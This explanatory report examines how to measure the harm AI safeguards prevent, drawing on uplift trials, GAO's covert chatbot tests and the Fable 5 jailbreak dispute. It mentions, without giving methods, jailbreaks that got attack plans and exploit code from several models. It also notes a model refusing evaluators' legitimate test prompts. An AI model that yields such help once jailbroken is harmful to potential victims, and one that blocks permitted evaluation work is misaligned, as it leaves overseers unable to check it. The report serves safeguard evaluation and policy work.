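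Finding a different chatbot that will help may not take long. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sought dangerous help with cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The model refused every direct request, but three fairly simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Each attack took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest reused, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model.

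Let D be the harm that a safeguard stops on its own model, and s the share of that harm that attackers go on to cause with another model or tool. The harm prevented in the world is then

D(1 − s).

Suppose the safeguards on a leading model stop 90 attacks a year, and 60 of the blocked attackers succeed with an open model instead. The safeguards then prevent 30 attacks, although the developer would count 90 from its own tests. The share of blocked attackers who succeed with an open model, s, is lower for tasks that only the best models can do, so safeguards on a leading model mostly prevent misuse of abilities that open models lack. This benefit shrinks as open models catch up.

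### Why testing a safeguard takes three groups

In an uplift trial, researchers ask people to attempt a task and give only some of them an AI model. If they assign the model at random, a difference in success too large to be luck must come from the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" doesn't specify a study's design or what the study estimates. This matters for safeguards because a trial can measure uplift with them on or off.

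Two groups are enough to find out whether a model helps people, but testing its safeguards takes three: people with no model, people with the safeguarded model, and people with the same model without safeguards. Their success rates correspond to what Clymer and colleagues call R(none), R(post) and R(pre).

Suppose 10% of people succeed with no model, 12% with the safeguarded model and 30% with the unprotected one. Releasing the safeguarded model adds 2 percentage points to the success rate, and the safeguards prevent a further 18. A trial without the unprotected group would show only the 2-point increase, so nobody could tell whether the safeguards worked or the model would have been little help without them. A trial without the safeguarded group would show that the unprotected model adds 20 points, but it wouldn't measure the effect of the model the developer plans to release.

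People in the safeguarded group also need access to published jailbreaks and a reason to get around the safeguards. Otherwise the trial measures how the safeguards affect volunteers who give up at the first refusal.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also recommends testing the model alone. If the model does equally well alone and with a person, the person may only be passing on its answers. If it does better alone, people aren't yet getting the most out of it, and a more skilled user could gain more than the trial suggests.

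### What the 2026 trials compared

None of the large recent trials had all three groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) had non-experts write attack plans, which experts then rated without knowing who had used a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial comparing a new model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3.

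| Trial | What the groups had | Result | Missing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 77 people: models with classifiers off, and internet; 76: internet only | 5.2% and 6.6% finished the core tasks | Model with classifiers on |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people in all: safeguarded models or internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models | Model without safeguards |
| Gupta and colleagues | 175 people: model; 178: internet only; 178: internet, then model | Material uplift in one of four domains | Safeguarded model, tested alongside |
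| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 10 people: Beam; 10: Kimi K3 | 1 and 2 people scored above zero | No model |

The tasks in the laboratory trial modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had no human guidance. Four of the 77 with models finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. If unprotected models gave novices so little help, safeguards on those models had almost no harm of this kind to prevent.

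But the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it, so the models might have raised completion from 6.6% to 17%. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people with models were more likely to reach the step, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. A later analysis that pooled the tasks put the typical gain at 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025 and are far weaker than today's. The researchers mention turning off only the classifiers, so refusal training may still have held back some answers.

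Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems, and those with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also attempted. Much of the difference from the laboratory result probably comes from the tasks, since a model can supply written answers but not manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study and recommends separate figures for different kinds of attacker. A lone novice may gain information but still lack practical skill, while an organized group can combine the information with skills and equipment it already has.

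In the same trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This suggests the safeguards didn't hinder them much, but they might not have noticed if a model gave a weaker answer. A comparison group using the models without safeguards would have shown whether accuracy rose. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

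Amazon's trial was the largest, with 527 reported participants, though the groups in its results add up to 531. Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts rated 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction, depending on the domain, with at least 19% in each of the other three domains. A test that only graded the model's answers would have flagged all four domains as dangerous.

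Amazon then added training and updated its content filter, and a follow-up test found no result above the thresholds. This was a sensible step before release, but it compares people tested at different times. Falling below a threshold also doesn't show how much the mitigations helped, since a tiny improvement or chance could move a result from just above the threshold to just below it.

The Beam trial had only ten people per group, too few to rule out a substantial success rate with either model. Participants had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, and two in ten with up to about 56%. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it can't show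 how much of either rate is due to the model.

A three-group trial of adequate size would be expensive. If safeguards cut the success rate from 15% to 5%, a trial needs about 140 people per group, or 420 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a cut from 15% to 10% takes nearly 700 per group. Developers could afford the 420-person trial for their most dangerous domains, but not for every update to a classifier.

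### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested how well safeguards work on commercial chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators posing as ordinary users got attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots helped plan bombings, and the other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid. Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but investigators got around them with common techniques. Experts judged the plans feasible, although the information in them wasn't new.

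Counting refusals and suspensions would have shown the safeguards as active in all four tests, even though they failed each time. The tests show that these safeguards didn't stop a user who kept trying, but they give only a rough idea of how often such a user would succeed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the test once per chatbot. Four successes in four tries are compatible with any true success rate above about 40%. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests.

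It is harder to say how much the chatbots added to the danger. GAO estimates that they did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. That could matter a great deal, because some people would lose interest or get caught during weeks of research. But measuring the time saved would require a second team to plan the same attacks with only a search engine, and measuring the safeguards' effect would require a third team with unprotected models. If the third team had needed one hour instead of 12, the safeguards would have delayed the attacker by 11 hours.

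### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government lifted the restriction on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique.

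Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

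This is the right kind of comparison, and few accounts of a jailbreak include one. It is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report added little danger, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because the same method might have worked on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the company had a strong interest in that conclusion. A test of the claim would use the jailbreak on flaws that the weaker models had failed to find.

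If Anthropic is right that attackers could already get the same results from weaker models, the new classifier had little effect on harm either, even though it blocks nearly every attempt to use the reported technique. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. It could still have been worthwhile, either because the technique might have led to something more dangerous or because adding the classifier got the model back to its users.

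Anthropic then worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for such findings. Anthropic's published draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for a finding of no practical consequence, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. They add the scores to get a level, which they may raise but not lower if it seems wrong. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first criterion, capability gain, the assessment ends at CJS-0, as in the Log4Shell example. By Anthropic's account of the weaker models, the Amazon finding would presumably also be rated CJS-0.

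When capability gain decides how developers respond to a bypass, they don't treat every bypass as an emergency. But this approach can miss harm when several models share a weakness. Suppose attackers can jailbreak any of three models to write the same exploit. Each jailbreak counts as zero gain because the other two models would do just as well, so no developer has reason to act, although fixing all three would prevent the harm. Similarly, removing either of the two identical filters described earlier changed nothing. Governments and industry bodies therefore also need to assess how much harm the models enable together.

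The episode affected other releases. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. A limited release gives testers more time, but trusted partners are unlikely to misuse a model, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what attackers will do.

### Usage data, account bans and before-and-after comparisons

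Developers can also watch what happens after release. Anthropic requires Fable 5 users' data to be stored for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and stop successful ones. Such records can show which attacks people try, but they are much less useful for measuring how much harm a safeguard prevents.

The number of accounts a developer bans depends on how much misuse there is and what share of it the developer detects. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model each month, and the developer catches and bans 20% of them, or 200. A new classifier then deters some attackers, so misuse falls to 600 accounts, and helps the developer catch half of those. Bans rise to 300 even though misuse has fallen by 40%. Bans could also fall because attackers had learned to hide. And a banned person may open another account or move to another model, where the developer can't see them.

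Counting blocked requests may also lead evaluators to credit the wrong safeguard. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, studied biology assistants that add their own controls to another company's model. Two of six set-ups passed a test of selective blocking, and both ran on Claude Opus. Opus by itself refused sensitive requests 55.3 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The added controls reduced this gap by 4.3 points in one set-up and didn't change it in the other. A log of final refusals would have made both sets of controls look effective. Mahato doesn't claim that biological risk fell, because the study didn't measure real-world outcomes.

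Known cases of misuse have a different bias, because they include only attackers who were caught. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) of only one confirmed case of an attacker using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, but inferred that states had been doing the same. A single confirmed case could mean that such attacks are rare or that investigators seldom recognize them. Failed attempts are just as hard to interpret. ABC News mentions that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with an Anthropic model. The safeguards may have stopped them, or the users may have lacked the skill and materials to succeed with any model.

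A developer could instead compare reports of harm before and after it adds a safeguard. Many other things change at the same time, including the number of users, the model itself and the jailbreaks in circulation. Developers also tend to act just after a bad month, and the next month would often have been better anyway. Introducing the safeguard in some places first helps with this, because the developer can subtract the change that happened without it:

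effect = (before − after, with the safeguard) − (before − after, without it).

If reports fall from 50 to 30 a month where the safeguard is on, and from 50 to 40 where it isn't, the safeguard's estimated effect is 10 fewer reports a month, not 20. This estimate assumes that both places would otherwise have followed the same trend and that attackers don't move between them. The method suits common harms such as fraud, but few people would accept leaving a safeguard against biological weapons off for half the world to get a cleaner estimate.

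Developers can learn almost nothing about the rarest harms by counting events. Suppose safeguards reduce the expected frequency of a catastrophic attack from once in ten years to once in a hundred. The chance of no such attack in a given year is about 90% without the safeguards and 99% with them, so a year without one is very weak evidence that the safeguards work. Developers have to estimate such risks from a model of what attackers do.

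### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

The example safety case from Clymer and colleagues attempts to measure real-world effect by treating safeguards as a delay for the attacker. As AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, the developer puts the red teams' results into an uplift model, which converts the delay into an estimate of risk. The conversion also uses separate tests of what the AI can do without safeguards and assumptions about who would misuse it.

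A simplified version shows how the calculation behaves. Suppose every attacker loses E days getting past the safeguards, and attackers differ in how long they will keep trying, with an average of m days. If their patience follows an exponential distribution, which means that in any given week the same share of those still trying will give up, then

R(post) = R(pre) × e^(−E/m).

If attackers' average patience is 10 days, a 20-day delay leaves 14% of the original risk. If their average patience is 40 days, the same delay leaves 61%. Red teams can measure the delay, E, at least for people like themselves, but no laboratory test can measure the average patience, m. A developer has to infer it from past attackers, most of whom had no AI model to help them.

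The number of attackers and the damage each could do are also very uncertain. Doubling either one doubles the estimated risk, so these estimates can easily determine whether the total stays below the developer's limit. But they appear in both R(pre) and R(post), so they cancel out when we calculate the share of risk that the safeguards remove.

The 14% depends most on the assumption that a blocked attacker has to find a way around the safeguards alone. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that takes 15 minutes to apply, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, E is practically zero and the whole risk returns. The same happens if the attacker can switch to an unprotected model that is equally good at the task, though the harm then no longer passes through the developer's own product. Mistakes about patience matter less. Quadrupling it from ten days to 40 raises the remaining risk to 61%, not 100%.

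For this reason, AISI wants the developer to keep measuring risk after release as part of the safety case, and to improve the safeguards or restrict the model if the risk gets too high. The formula can show how much a quick response reduces risk. If a public jailbreak works for 30 days of the year and the 14% applies the rest of the time, about 21% of the original risk remains on average. If it works for 180 days, 56% remains. Open-weight developers can't respond this way because they can't update other people's copies.

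A developer may also be able to argue that a model is safe enough without any safeguards. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had roughly the right design for such an argument, since it compared access to largely unprotected models with no access to a model, but its result was too imprecise to support one. An argument that relies on safeguards needs evidence about them as well. In both cases, the developer should publish how the estimate changes when attackers share jailbreaks or switch models. If the decision to release depends on attackers doing neither, readers can then judge how likely that is.

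### The case for outside auditors

The developer, who profits from the release, has so far chosen the attackers, the comparison and the acceptable risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, as they have learned to do in other industries. Publishing more information wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some details have to stay confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. The paper proposes independent auditors with access to private information, much like financial auditors.

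Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. The next level gives auditors more access and a broader view of the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

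There is some evidence that outside testers find weaknesses developers miss. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that the organization's testers found GPT-5's safeguards stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models, but still bypassed all the ones that act in real time. OpenAI dealt with the weakness before release. If only OpenAI's own team had tested the safeguards, the weakness might have reached users.

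Auditors need special access to make the comparisons described here. Testers with the access that OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute could in principle compare the same model with and without protection, but outsiders who use the public product can't. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several organizations that were unable to test Fable 5 fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some also held back private test questions because Anthropic would store them for 30 days.

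An independent auditor still has a reason to be lenient if the company pays it and can choose another next year. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. These problems are serious, but a company that audits itself has a stronger reason to be lenient than any auditor it hires.

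An auditor can rerun the attacks, check that the tested safeguards are the ones users will get, and ask whether the company chose its assumptions to suit its release date. In the Fable 5 dispute, an auditor with access to the Amazon report could have given the same tasks to weaker models and then tried the jailbreak on harder tasks. However, an auditor is no better able than a developer to observe how patient attackers are.

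Brundage and colleagues point out that audit findings can also go out of date within days or weeks, and they want each finding to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. A finding about safeguards should lapse, for example, when a jailbreak that works on the model becomes public or when an open model with the same dangerous abilities is released. After a jailbreak, the safeguards would need to be tested again. A new open model wouldn't change the test results, but the safeguards would prevent less harm.
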